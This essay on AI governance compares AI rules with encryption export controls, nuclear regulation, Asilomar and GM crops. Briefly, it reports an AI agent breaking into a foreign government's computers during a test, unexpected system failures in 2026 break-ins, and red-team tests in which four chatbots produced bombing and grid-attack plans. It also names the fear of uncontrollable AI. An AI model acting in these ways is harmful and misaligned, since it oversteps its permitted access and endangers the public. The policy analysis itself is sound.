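The history of encryption, software that scrambles messages so outsiders cannot read them, offers a warning for AI rules. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the United States restricted exports of strong encryption during and after the Cold War. The people security agencies most feared could get it anyway, and American software firms lost customers to foreign rivals. Programmers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into common standards. Researchers were still finding security holes from that practice in 2015 and 2023, long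 after the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

Unlike encryption software, large models depend on something physical. Developers train them on huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Many proposals would therefore control chips roughly as nuclear treaties control uranium and plutonium. Vermeer warns that this control would fail if people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers. So chip controls may delay the danger, but a government would be unwise to rely on them permanently.

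The older episodes offer less help with rivalry between countries, because the countries involved were rarely in a race. At Asilomar, even the Soviet delegation joined the consensus. President Emmanuel Macron of France has warned that if American and Chinese companies lead in AI, Europe may have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a model of technology races that suggests closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. The model also suggests that spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

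Rivalry between countries is a good argument against expensive rules that only one country adopts. The state laws' reporting duties do not slow a company down much, so the argument is weak against them. Rivalry can also lead to bad rules, and the American ban on foreign drones may be an example.

When Vermeer wrote in 2024, descriptions of an AI catastrophe were less detailed than those of nuclear war, and he doubted that speculative risks could support a strong consensus. He also thought that a serious incident could change this, and the break-ins of 2026 partly have. They did little direct harm, but, like Three Mile Island, they showed systems failing in ways that the people in charge had not expected. They are good evidence for more reporting and better-controlled tests, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

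Evidence that K-12 bacteria reliably die outside the laboratory settled the question of their safety, but more evidence will not necessarily do the same for AI. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". If developers cannot verify what a model will do, a clean test result should reassure us less than the K-12 evidence did.

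Pindyck's reasoning supports acting early against a threat of permanent harm, using rules that are easy to drop. Reporting duties, audits and a temporary hold on one model can all be dropped easily. A new agency with a fixed duty to decide whether to approve each model may be harder to remove, since it could last for decades whatever the evidence showed.

### Rules like those for nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the most popular comparison for people who want strict controls on AI. Altman has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She argues that the comparison is useful even though the technologies differ greatly, because it helps people think precisely about rivalry, see which policies would fail, and take ambitious proposals seriously.

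The second of those uses is the most convincing. After 1945 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to lock in American dominance and refused. Rivals would probably also refuse a plan for AI that protects one country's lead. Katja Grace studied an earlier effort, the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anybody had built a bomb, and found limited or ambiguous success.

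Grace also wrote a case study of Asilomar to see whether it supports early work on AI risk. Asilomar is a limited precedent for AI because the biologists could already do the experiments that worried them, and a small group of them largely agreed on what might go wrong. Vermeer finds no such agreement about AI, and he points out that AI developers promptly ignored the 2023 call for a pause, including many who had signed it. The later history of genetics is a better guide to how such a pause might end. Scientists asked for a halt to editing human embryos that would become babies, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had done it, and other scientists had known and not stopped him.

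Most of these comparisons concern weapons and treaties. Nuclear power stations are the more relevant example for ordinary safety rules, and their history is a reason not to license each AI model through long reviews whose requirements change partway through. Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from the nuclear industry in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He thinks that one reckless AI company can damage all the others, and that AI companies should regulate themselves as nuclear operators did.

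American utilities set up such a system after Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experienced engineers to inspect member plants and compares the results, which probably explains part of the long fall in reported incidents. But the utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew, and the NRC could shut a plant that ignored its peers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and 74% of Americans have little or no trust in their leaders. Bhardwaj himself calls government regulation essential. Inspection by peers would be a useful addition to the audits Illinois requires, but a poor replacement for them.

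### Panic or neglect?

Lind thinks that rushed regulation is bad and that existing law, with some changes, can deal with AI. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has also said that prosecutors can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products, though she would accept new rules too. Lind's main argument is that there is no single thing called AI. Medicine, banking and defence each have their own dangers and their own regulators, who know more about those dangers than a new AI agency would.

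The argument for relying on existing law is a good one for most uses of AI. Old American laws dealt reasonably well with the food safety of GM crops, but not with resistant weeds, which no agency thought were its job. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks into a foreign government's computers during a test is not a matter for medical or banking regulators. Existing law works better when somebody has a duty to report, because prosecutors can act only after they learn about the damage. Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months.

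Others think governments are underreacting. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Kornbluh writes that the emergency has already arrived. She cites, among other evidence, a test in which federal investigators posing as attackers got workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots, each in less than 12 hours.

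They are right that Congress has been slow, and missed hazards can do enormous harm. But "aggressively" gives lawmakers little guidance, and those who moved fastest in the older cases sometimes chose the wrong target. McGuire makes a more useful version of the argument. He expects AI to disrupt so many lives that voters will force Congress to act, probably around the 2028 election, and he wants careful rules in place before then. Even people who think the danger is exaggerated have a reason to agree, because a modest law passed in 2027 might prevent a much worse one passed in a panic.

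In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with both the AI industry and its critics. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In their view, some critics share the industry's mistake of treating the technology as all that matters, and so put all their effort into slowing it down. Others defend existing institutions as if they should never change, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

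They accept that slowing change can buy time, but they object to treating delay as the goal. Europe's long deadlock over growing GM crops supports that objection.

Kapoor and colleagues would put much more effort into resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents. They think capable models will remain widely available, so rules for a few large developers cannot be enough. Examples might include fixing old software in hospitals and keeping power stations able to run without their usual computers. The history of false alarms is a reason to favor such measures, because they protect people from human attackers and ordinary breakdowns even if the fears about AI prove exaggerated. Governments can also pay for them without first reaching an agreement with China.

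Resilience also has limits. Replacing old systems takes years and would do little against the worst outcome people fear, an AI system that humans could no longer control. To address that danger, governments still need to know what is happening inside AI laboratories, and they learn too little under current reporting laws.
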